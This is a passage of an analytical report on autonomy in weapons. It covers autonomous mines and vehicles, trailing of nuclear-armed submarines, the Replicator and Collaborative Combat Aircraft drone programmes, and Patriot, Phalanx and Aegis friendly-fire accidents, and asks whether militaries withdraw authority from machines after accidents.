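Its successor, Hammerhead, works in much the same way. Military Aerospace's *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare* (2026) describes a capsule tethered above the seabed, with an acoustic sensor to detect and classify submarines and a modified Mark 54 torpedo to attack them. Intended locations include narrow passages and contested coastal waters. In March 2026 the navy added $21.5 million to the programme, with completion due in January 2027, according to Naval Today's *US Navy ups Hammerhead anti-submarine mine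 order to enhance undersea warfare* (2026). The navy wants uncrewed vehicles to lay Hammerheads, according to Defense Daily's *General Dynamics Wins Hammerhead Prototype Mine Contract*. It could then both lay the mines and attack submarines without a crew, even if the vehicle laying them never had authority to attack.

These mines are a weaker precedent for a vehicle that travels. A vehicle with a range of 1,800 kilometres could go out 900 kilometres in any direction and return. If it could attack anywhere within that distance, it would threaten an area of up to 2.5 million square kilometres, about 15,000 times the area that one CAPTOR could threaten. It would meet far more ships that its programmers had not thought about. Governments can also warn shipping away from a minefield, but a warning about a vehicle that might be anywhere in an area that large would be of little use.

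A navy could again narrow the area, allowing attacks only inside a box of 20 by 20 kilometres, for three days, on one class of submarine. The vehicle would then resemble a mine that can move itself into position. Even so, a submarine's sound may identify its class without identifying its country, because several navies operate Russian-built Kilo-class submarines.

### Orders for a crew and orders for software

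Crewed submarines have the same difficulty with communication, and navies have dealt with it by delegating decisions to captains in advance. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Captains thousands of kilometres from their commanders then chose which ships to sink without seeking approval for each attack.

Predelegation can also leave the most sensitive attacks to the government. During the Falklands War of 1982, the British submarine HMS *Conqueror* found the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* outside Britain's exclusion zone around the islands. The submarine's rules allowed it to attack the cruiser inside the zone, but not outside. It followed the cruiser and reported to London, where ministers changed the rules on 2 May. *Conqueror* sank the cruiser that day, killing 323 people.

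*Conqueror* could wait because it was fast enough to keep up with the cruiser, which a battery-powered vehicle at 10 knots often would not be. The episode still shows that a submarine out of regular contact does not need unlimited permission to attack. Its commanders can set a boundary and require it to contact them for permission to do anything beyond it.

Navies may not be able to give software the same orders they give a captain. A captain who hears something odd can consider whether the government would still want the attack, for example if the target is towing a damaged ship full of survivors or part of a news broadcast suggests that a ceasefire has begun. Software will call off the attack only if its makers anticipated the situation or trained it well enough to recognise that something is wrong. People also accept a captain's mistakes partly because a court can question the captain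 afterwards.

### Following nuclear-armed submarines

The greatest strategic worry concerns submarines that carry nuclear missiles. They give a country its most secure second strike because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that growing numbers of uncrewed vessels could detect these submarines and follow them. An uncrewed vessel might wait outside a base, detect a submarine as it leaves and follow it for weeks, all without contacting anyone.

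Crewed attack submarines waited near enemy bases in this way during the Cold War. Uncrewed vehicles would be cheaper, so a navy could afford more of them, but following a submarine is hard. Active sonar sends out pulses of sound, which use a lot of energy and alert the submarine. Passive sonar is silent, but hearing the low frequencies that matter generally requires a long towed antenna. Most uncrewed vehicles also depend on batteries, although Russia's Poseidon torpedo reportedly runs on a reactor. A vehicle with the Dive-XL's range would run out of energy after 17 days at 5 knots, while a submarine's patrol typically lasts two months or more. If the submarine sped up to 20 knots and the vehicle stayed at 5, the submarine would be 15 nautical miles ahead within an hour.

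Fixed sensors could help, but only in a small part of the ocean. Furgolle estimates that about 25 of the US Navy's planned TRAPS seabed sensors would be needed to cover a square of 200 by 200 nautical miles. The navy plans to buy around 50, which would cover less than 1 percent of the North Atlantic. Furgolle also assumes a submarine moving at 15 knots, and one on a quiet patrol would be slower and harder to hear.

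An attacker would have to find nearly every submarine, since a single survivor could destroy many cities. Suppose five are at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of keeping track of each one. The chance of keeping track of all five is only 59 percent, if failures are independent. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, calls continuous tracking of every such submarine impossible. Furgolle is more cautious, treating armed drones that could find and attack them in the open ocean as a long-term possibility. *Fluid Foundations*, a journal article on submarine detection, describes the ocean's transparency as a matter of degree. That seems right, because better sensors could worry a government long before they exposed its whole fleet.

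A government that believed its submarines were being followed, even by unarmed vessels, might sink the followers, send more submarines to sea or, in a crisis, fear that it had to use its missiles before losing them. But a follower that stays silent can't report the submarine's position to its headquarters, so it contributes little to a planned first strike unless it can also attack.

The follower's owners could arm it and keep the decision to attack by broadcasting a short order. At a depth of 100 metres, or 40 skin depths for a 10 kHz signal, almost nothing of that signal would remain, while a 76 Hz signal would keep about 3 percent of its strength. Russia and China have built transmitters for frequencies this low, but the United States dismantled its own. Without such a transmitter, the follower would have to keep an antenna near the surface, and might still miss the order or reveal its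 position.

The other option is an order given before departure, such as "attack if the submarine prepares to launch". People would choose the target and the condition, but the software would decide whether the condition had been met, perhaps from the sound of missile hatches opening. Crews also open hatches in drills. If the software misclassified a drill as launch preparation, the vehicle would sink a nuclear-armed submarine and could start a nuclear war. The software would therefore have strategic authority, even though the vehicle had only one target and one torpedo.

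## Has the Pentagon managed to field autonomy at scale?

Much of the pressure to give machines authority arises only once an armed force owns more weapons than its people can supervise. The Pentagon's two best-known attempts to buy autonomous systems in quantity are Replicator, a two-year rush to field thousands of cheap drones, and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a jet-powered drone that will fly alongside crewed fighters and cost up to about $30 million.

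### Replicator's promise

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 and promised to field "multiple thousands" of uncrewed systems, in the air, at sea and elsewhere, within 18 to 24 months. They would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept losing many. Hicks wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon also hoped China would have to spend more to destroy each drone than the drone had cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025).

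*Move Fast and Scale*, by Hicks and Sherman, who was her speechwriter, recounts how officials arrived at this goal. Hicks wanted one ambitious project with a short deadline to prove that the Pentagon could cross the "valley of death" between a working prototype and mass production. A small team, advised by Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, looked for drones that the armed services had already budgeted for and judged that enough of them would be ready within two years. The team expected to need about $500 million a year for two years. The plan depended on buying and building drones quickly and did not require a breakthrough in AI.

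### What arrived by August 2025

By the deadline, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of drones. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase until a few months earlier, confirmed this while declaring "mission accomplished" (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) the same. The exact number is secret (The Washington Times, 2025), but even 999 drones would be less than half of 2,000, the smallest number that could reasonably count as "multiple thousands".

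Officials told MeriTalk that the programme had thousands more drones on contract, which strengthens Allen's case. But Hicks had promised to deliver drones to soldiers, not only to order them. Ukraine may have been using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month when the Pentagon launched Replicator, so it probably used more in a month than Replicator delivered in two years.

Money was one obstacle. Hicks launched the programme between budget cycles, so the Pentagon had to ask Congress to move $300 million from other purposes. A month before the launch, Senate appropriators had warned against letting the Pentagon start new programmes outside the normal budget review. Congress then appropriated $200 million for fiscal 2024, and the Pentagon requested another $500 million for 2025. The American drone industry was also small, because the Chinese company DJI had nearly cornered the market for small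 commercial drones and many of their parts.

The military analyst Bill Greenwalt predicted the delay in October 2023, when he told a House hearing that the Pentagon's buying system could not meet Replicator's timetable except in very limited circumstances. The problem extends beyond drones. GAO, the federal auditor, found in its 2026 review of weapons programmes that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget.

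Comparing Replicator with Ukraine is slightly unfair, though. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars and only has to reach the front line. A drone for a war around Taiwan might have to cross hundreds of kilometres of sea in bad weather, and the Congressional Research Service questioned whether the chosen systems had enough range. A budget of $1 billion for 3,000 systems is about $330,000 each, which is plenty for a quadcopter but very little for a large underwater vehicle.

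The drones were also less autonomous than the programme's language suggested. Even if all the promised thousands had arrived on time, people would still have chosen most of the targets. The Pentagon confirmed that it had chosen the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones, and the C-100 quadcopter. The Switchblade 600's operator finds the target on a video feed and can still call off the attack while the weapon is diving. The Ghost-X is mainly a reconnaissance drone. Seven companies supplied software for communication, control and cooperation between drones, but the Congressional Research Service judged that swarming would probably require further advances in AI or networking.

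Hicks and Sherman argue that Replicator's core has survived the change of government, and they quote the American commander in the Pacific as saying of it in December 2025, "It's alive." They are defending their own programme, but the military did continue to field some systems. By late November 2025 it had deployed a squadron of cheap one-way attack drones, called LUCAS, to the Middle East.

### Collisions at sea

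The navy's drone boats had trouble with tasks much simpler than choosing a target. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat had stalled during a test off California the month before, and a second had hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea the other. A few weeks before that test, a support boat was towing another BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water.

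Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other suppliers. The Defense Innovation Unit, which also ran Replicator, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. A large mixed fleet requires combining one company's boats with another's software, so these failures matter more than their small scale suggests.

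The navy continued with drone boats anyway. Defense One reported that in June 2026 one of them rescued the crew of a helicopter that had come down at sea, apparently the first rescue of its kind.

### A fighter drone with two kinds of software

The Air Force's CCA programme has kept to its schedule much better. In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). The Air Force wants these drones to carry missiles and sensors into airspace that would be very dangerous for crewed fighters. It also wants to get more aircraft for the same money.

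Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that each aircraft runs separate flight and mission software. The flight software handles the basics of flying. The mission software acts as an "AI pilot" that turns a person's basic directions into particular manoeuvres. For example, an F-35 pilot might tell a CCA to watch the sky 50 kilometres to the north. The mission software would work out a path, and the flight software would move the control surfaces to follow it.

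| Part of a mission | Who or what handles it |
|---|---|
| Taking off and landing | Flight software, after a person presses a button |
| Where to go and what to do there | A human operator, in basic directions |
| Which manoeuvres to make | Mission software |
| Keeping the aircraft stable | Flight software |
| Whether to release a weapon | A human operator |
| The steps of firing it | The aircraft, within limits that the pilot sets |

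The government owns the technical standard that connects mission software to the aircraft, so it can install one company's software on another's drone and change software suppliers without buying new drones. By February 2026, software from RTX Collins was flying on the YFQ-42A and software from Shield AI on the YFQ-44A, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. The same arrangement would make it easy to give the aircraft more discretion later. An airframe bought in 2027 might fly for many years, and its mission software could change every few months during that time.

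### Who fires the missile?

In July, D'Urso (2026) reported in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* that the YFQ-44A had fired its first air-to-air missile, an AIM-120, over the Mojave Desert. The test showed that the drone could launch a missile, but because the target was digital, it did not show whether the drone could find and shoot down an enemy. Rogoway (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the YFQ-42A followed in November, launching its missile from an internal weapons bay. Earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out its operators' commands precisely.

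The U.S. Air Force promises in its announcement of the first shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

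These statements are compatible if the pilot picks a particular enemy aircraft and the CCA does the rest, such as getting into range, passing the target's position to the missile and launching it. The pilot would have about as much authority as the operator of MaXon's interceptor in Ukraine, who chooses each Shahed on a screen. But the parameters could be much looser, with the pilot approving only a description such as "anything hostile in this area for the next three minutes". The Air Force's promise rules this out only if it requires a person to decide on each target separately, and the announcement does not describe the parameters.

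### A crash and a production order

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the Californian desert. The aircraft was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new design. YFQ-42A flights had resumed by 21 May with corrected software. Because the fault was in the flight software, the crash reveals little about how well the "AI pilot" makes decisions.

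Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, called the crash "failing forward", a description that would have been shocking if a pilot had died. Without a crew, the expected harm from an accident falls, and the earlier game of two rivals suggests that this makes delegation more attractive. This applies only to accidents that destroy the drone itself, because shooting down an airliner would be just as terrible whether or not the aircraft that fired had a pilot.

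On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered both drones into production, four months ahead of schedule. It plans to buy over 150 by the end of the decade, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The price is secret, but Helfrich said it meets or beats the goal of roughly $30 million, a third of the price of an F-35, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Three companies are still competing to supply the mission software that will normally fly the drones, and the Air Force will choose a main supplier by summer 2027, about a year after ordering the aircraft.

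The Air Force has also raised its targets. It originally wanted more than 100 CCAs on order or delivered by 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. By September 2026 it wanted at least 500 by 2032, as Trevithick (2026) reports in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, and it eventually wants about 1,000. If it had 150 at the end of 2030, the factories would have to deliver about 175 a year to reach 500 by the end of 2032. That seems possible for aircraft already in production, but the two drones were still firing their first missiles in late 2026, and the Pentagon may miss this target as it did with Replicator.

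### From a small office to a four-star command

Hegseth broke up Replicator in 2025. He moved its second phase, on defences against small drones, to a new task force that made its first purchase in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced the rest late in 2025, with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group, about 240 times as much, CSIS reports.

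Congress decides how much of the Pentagon's request to fund, and its earlier funding was far smaller. Besides the $200 million for Replicator, Congress provided about $1.4 billion for developing CCA through two laws in fiscal 2025. Roughly half came from a budget reconciliation act, outside the regular annual appropriations.

In July 2026 Hegseth created the post of a single manager for uncrewed systems, who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands are the senior headquarters that direct American forces in a region, such as the Pacific, or for a function, such as special operations. A four-star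 officer would lead the new command with "service-like authorities", which would probably let it buy equipment and train people much as the Army or Navy does.

A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command. Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs trader who had been directing the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that their 30 November memo requires initial capability by 1 October 2027. The team must consult Congress about the command's authorities by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January. Congress must still authorise the command by law. If it doesn't, the memo's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate whatever authorities he already has.

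The Autonomous Warfare Command is a human organisation whose approved mission is to bring the armed forces and industry together to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and keep adapting them. The Pentagon is also creating career paths for soldiers who specialise in robotics. None of this gives a machine authority over a target, let alone a campaign. A four-star commander would be another senior officer whom Congress could question when something went wrong.

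The command might still change who makes decisions, because it could get different drone systems to exchange data, a problem that now takes up people's time. In CSIS's paper on orchestration software, Bondar and Mande complain that each American service is building its own version and that each drone manufacturer supplies software for its own drones. By contrast, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators, Ukraine's Delta connects every drone, sensor and weapon in one network. In May 2026 the Army brought manufacturers to Fort Carson in Colorado for a sprint to get their systems to exchange data.

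While the software remains this fragmented, officers must do much of the coordination, and no program has complete enough information to run a campaign. A single command with tens of billions of dollars would have a good chance of building one shared system. The command would then own software that could gradually take over operational decisions, even though the Pentagon had created the command to buy drones.

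### Do more drones mean fewer human decisions?

CSIS found that an FPV strike in Ukraine takes three to six people. At that rate, flying 1,000 drones at once would take 3,000 to 6,000 people, so an army that buys drones in the thousands will have to automate some of the work. The Congressional Research Service lists staffing among its questions about Replicator.

The army does not have to automate the decision to attack, which occupies only one member of an FPV team. Suppose software flew the drones and searched for targets, and a person again took 40 seconds to approve each attack. One person could approve 90 attacks an hour, so 12 people could handle 1,000 drones if the drones found their targets at an even rate over an hour. If all 1,000 found targets within five minutes, the army would need 134 people. That is a large team for one raid, but a small fraction of the 3,000 or more it would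 need if people also flew the drones.

The number of drones in a warehouse matters even less. An army that uses 100 drones a day has the same approval problem whether it owns 300 or 3,000. A large stock creates pressure to delegate only when commanders want to use much of it at once.

Jamming could defeat this arrangement, because hiring more people doesn't help when the radio links fail. A commander with a dozen drones might then call off the attack, but a government that has spent $54 billion on a force that depends on radio will be much more tempted to let the drones choose their own targets. Mass and jamming together are therefore a stronger reason to delegate engagement authority than mass alone.

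With CCA, the constraint is the pilot's attention. In 2023, the Air Force assumed in its planning that each of about 500 advanced fighters would have two drones. A pilot would not have hundreds of attacks to approve, but might have only a few seconds for each while also trying to avoid a missile. The Congressional Research Service says future software may respond to changes in battle faster and more effectively than human operators, and suggests that Congress weigh the risks of relying on it more. The Air Force could have another operator outside the fight approve attacks, but this would again require a reliable link.

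Having more drones does not by itself transfer any campaign decision to software. A commander with 3,000 drones faces the same choice between airfields and bridges as one with 300. But dividing 3,000 drones among several hundred targets every day is too much work for a staff to do by hand. Software will have to do it, and that software will also set some of the priorities, as with a national network of interceptors.

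## Have militaries taken authority back from machines after accidents?

In the earlier game of two rivals, accidents limit delegation only if governments expect the harm from accidents to exceed the benefit of delegating. Air defence is the best test of whether real accidents have this effect, because armed forces have let machines fire there for decades and have sometimes hit their own side. The best-documented case is the American Patriot missile system, which killed two British airmen and an American pilot during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

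### How Patriot came to fire by itself

In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. Early studies by Hawley and others suggested that Patriot's software was too "brittle" for this, handling unusual or ambiguous objects badly. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using its automatic mode.

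Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in the Gulf War of 1991 because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for an operator to manage each step of an interception. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. After the war, the Army was very confident in the system and kept using automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned about the risks in a 1992 paper but did not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

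### The Tornado and the Hornet

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The Tornado did not reply to the battery's identification query. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

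The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributing causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because it lost power, without any warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew knew little about what else was in the air. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was largely cut off from headquarters.

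The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The British summary describes the crew as launching the missile, so people had engagement authority, at least formally, but they had little basis for disagreeing with the software. The American investigation concluded that the crew had followed the rules and was not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

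Commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently because they now wanted another check before Patriot fired. The software stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

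According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to get the launchers ready, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready therefore fired at once. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor's seeker found an American F/A-18 Hornet returning to an aircraft carrier. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

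The standby rule had put a person back in the loop, but the officer approved an attack without realising it.

The much shorter official summary stated that two batteries had misidentified the Hornet as a missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but it did not explain how, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings, partly because the head of US Central Command had asked for a review (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

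### What changed after 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. The board found three shortcomings behind the friendly fire. The radio identification system worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft shared too little information. Patriot's operating procedures, designed for heavy missile attacks, were "largely automatic", which did not suit this war.

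Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. If software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would still raise about four false alarms, nearly half the number of real missiles. Patriot could therefore misidentify very few flights and still hit friendly aircraft in a large share of its engagements. Hawley points out that two of its 11 engagements did.

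The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It expected future wars to be harder, with Patriot defending against missiles and aircraft at the same time, and thought this made human oversight more necessary.

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, went much further after the Hornet's loss. It barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically authorised the shot. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for such a request. In a hypothetical attack by six missiles, Patriot has two minutes to fire at them all. If the controllers handle requests one at a time and take 30 seconds over each, they can authorise only four shots, and two missiles will get through.

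Iraq had no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to shoot at, so the rule did the coalition no harm. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley published his account in January 2017, almost 14 years later.

The Army added another check on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. In tests of new software, crews kept making similar mistakes when something unexpected happened. Staying alert is also very hard when almost nothing happens, which Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if the rules require human control.

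### Older accidents with guns and ships

During an Iraqi missile attack on American ships in the Gulf in February 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*, without seriously hurting anyone. Automation was the main cause, since the gun was in automatic mode and selected the target and opened fire without an order.

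In June 1996 an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a practice target for the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri*. The destroyer's Phalanx gun locked on to the aircraft instead and shot it down, though both crew members ejected safely. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. The aircraft would probably have survived if the gun's computer had locked on to the target or the officer had waited.

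No navy is known to have given up the automatic mode because of either accident. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen still counted Phalanx among the weapons that could engage targets by themselves. The accidents had killed nobody, and switching off this mode would remove a ship's last defence against a missile seconds away.

An accident at Lohatlha, South Africa, in October 2007 was much deadlier but is weaker evidence about automation. An anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise. Early press reports pointed to a possible computer fault, which made the gun a popular example of a robot killing people. But the official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, so the accident gave the army little reason to take decisions away from software.

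On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing. But crew members, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain ordered the crew to fire. The Navy's inquiry attributed the disaster mainly to people misreading correct data under stress.

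*Machine Failing* (2024) disputes explanations of this kind. It argues that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contributed to both this disaster and the Patriot accidents. This seems partly right about the *Vincennes*, because the main displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and somebody had to compare successive altitude readings. But the displays only informed the decision to fire. The captain made that decision, so the Navy could not respond by taking it away from Aegis.

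### Friendly fire in the Red Sea and the Gulf

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

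The crew had been fighting off drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, and believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. After somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer on watch for the carrier group took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire.

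Faulty software therefore contributed a lot to the mistake, but a person made the decision. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the investigation found the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available. The identification problem also affected other ships. The Navy replaced the captain, started 15 training initiatives and spent over $55 million on fixing faults in Aegis. None of these measures reduced the software's role, and if the repairs work, captains will have better reason to trust it. The Navy has redacted many of the investigation's conclusions, so it may also have made undisclosed changes to how ships are allowed to use automation.

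U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" from the crew and poor cohesion in the carrier group. It does not mention the software. *Machine Failing* describes a similar response after the destroyer USS *John McCain* hit a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations also found problems with the navigation software. A navy that blames its sailors will retrain or dismiss them, and has no reason to reconsider what it delegates to the machine.

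The 2026 war with Iran shows that people can also be too quick to suspect a machine. On 2 March, U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American fighters to "Kuwaiti air defenses", and rumours spread that a ground-based missile system was to blame. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* soon reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was probably responsible, which would mean that a pilot fired. The War Zone noted that the damage to one of the aircraft fitted this explanation.

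An American F-16 also went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Central Command's preliminary explanation is "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Nobody has yet suggested that automation played a part. Neither incident belongs in a comparison of how armed forces responded to a machine's mistake.

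### Do accidents hold delegation back?

| Accident | What automation contributed | Authority withdrawn from the machine | For how long | Did it return under heavier attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | A poor display; people misread correct data | None; the captain had decided | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Phalanx on *Jarrett*, 1991 | It chose the wrong target and fired | None known | Does not apply | The gun never lost it |
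| Phalanx on *Yūgiri*, 1996 | It locked on to the wrong object; an officer ordered fire too early | None known | Does not apply | The gun never lost it |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | It misclassified the jet; the crew fired | Firing without a person first readying a launcher | Under two weeks, until stricter rules replaced it | No, but a false alarm defeated the check |
| Patriot and the Hornet, 2003 | It followed a false track and fired automatically | Firing without Air Force approval | At least until 2017 | Not in 2003, when no further missiles came |
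| South African gun, 2007 | Probably nothing; a mechanical part failed | None known | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Faulty identification; the captain decided | None announced | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Only the Patriot accidents clearly led an armed force to take authority away from a machine. The restriction was still in place almost 14 years later, which suggests that accidents can limit a machine's authority for a long time. The machine had killed friendly airmen, and the Air Force, whose pilots were at risk, had the power to restrict the Army's weapon. If the Air Force had lacked that power, the Army might have settled for better training.

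But a restriction can also last because following it carries little risk. The Air Force imposed its rule just as the missile threat ended, so no attack tested the rule in 2003. Patriot's earlier history is more worrying, because the Army's 1984 guidance against automatic mode gave way in 1991, the first time crews faced ballistic missiles in combat. That guidance was a precaution, not a response to an accident, but its failure shows how quickly a limit can disappear when people cannot keep up. Hawley criticizes automatic mode, but even he thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive together.

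Mass attacks don't always have this effect. Ukraine faces hundreds of drones a night and still mostly plans to have a person approve each interception, partly because a propeller-driven drone leaves much more time to respond than a ballistic missile does. Most likely, armed forces restrict machines after a serious accident, then restore the machines' authority against weapons that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. This conclusion is tentative because it rests largely on one missile system.

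The longer trend also suggests that accidents do not slow the shift of authority to machines for long. *Meaning-less human control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines 28 air defence systems and several of their worst failures, including the Patriot accidents and Flight 655. In a summary with the same title, Bode (2021) says that decades of developing and using such systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control over particular uses of force. An army could keep requiring a person to approve every shot, even as that person became less and less able to refuse.

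The public record is too incomplete to show how often machines make mistakes. Nearly all these accidents involve defensive weapons, because those are the ones armed forces have allowed to fire by themselves. Mistakes that hurt nobody rarely become public. Outsiders know about Patriot's near misses in 1991 largely because other aircraft were hit later, and about the third jet that *Gettysburg* targeted largely because another had just been hit. Commanders may have quietly restricted some systems after mistakes like these, or they may have known about the mistakes and changed nothing.

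Accidents would probably do even less to make militaries take authority back from software that plans campaigns. When a Patriot missile shot down a Tornado, there was a wreck, two families wanted an explanation, and investigators could reconstruct the last minute. If planning software sent aircraft to bomb the wrong bridges for a month, every bomb might still hit its assigned target, and there might be no single event to investigate.

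## Are AI agents taking over campaign planning?

The officers on an operational staff plan a campaign for a commander. Software would have to do some of their work before it could bomb the wrong bridges for a month. The United States has already given AI tools part of this work. It used them in its 2026 war with Iran and is paying companies to build agents that would do more. No government has announced that software may adopt a campaign plan by itself.

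### What an operational staff does

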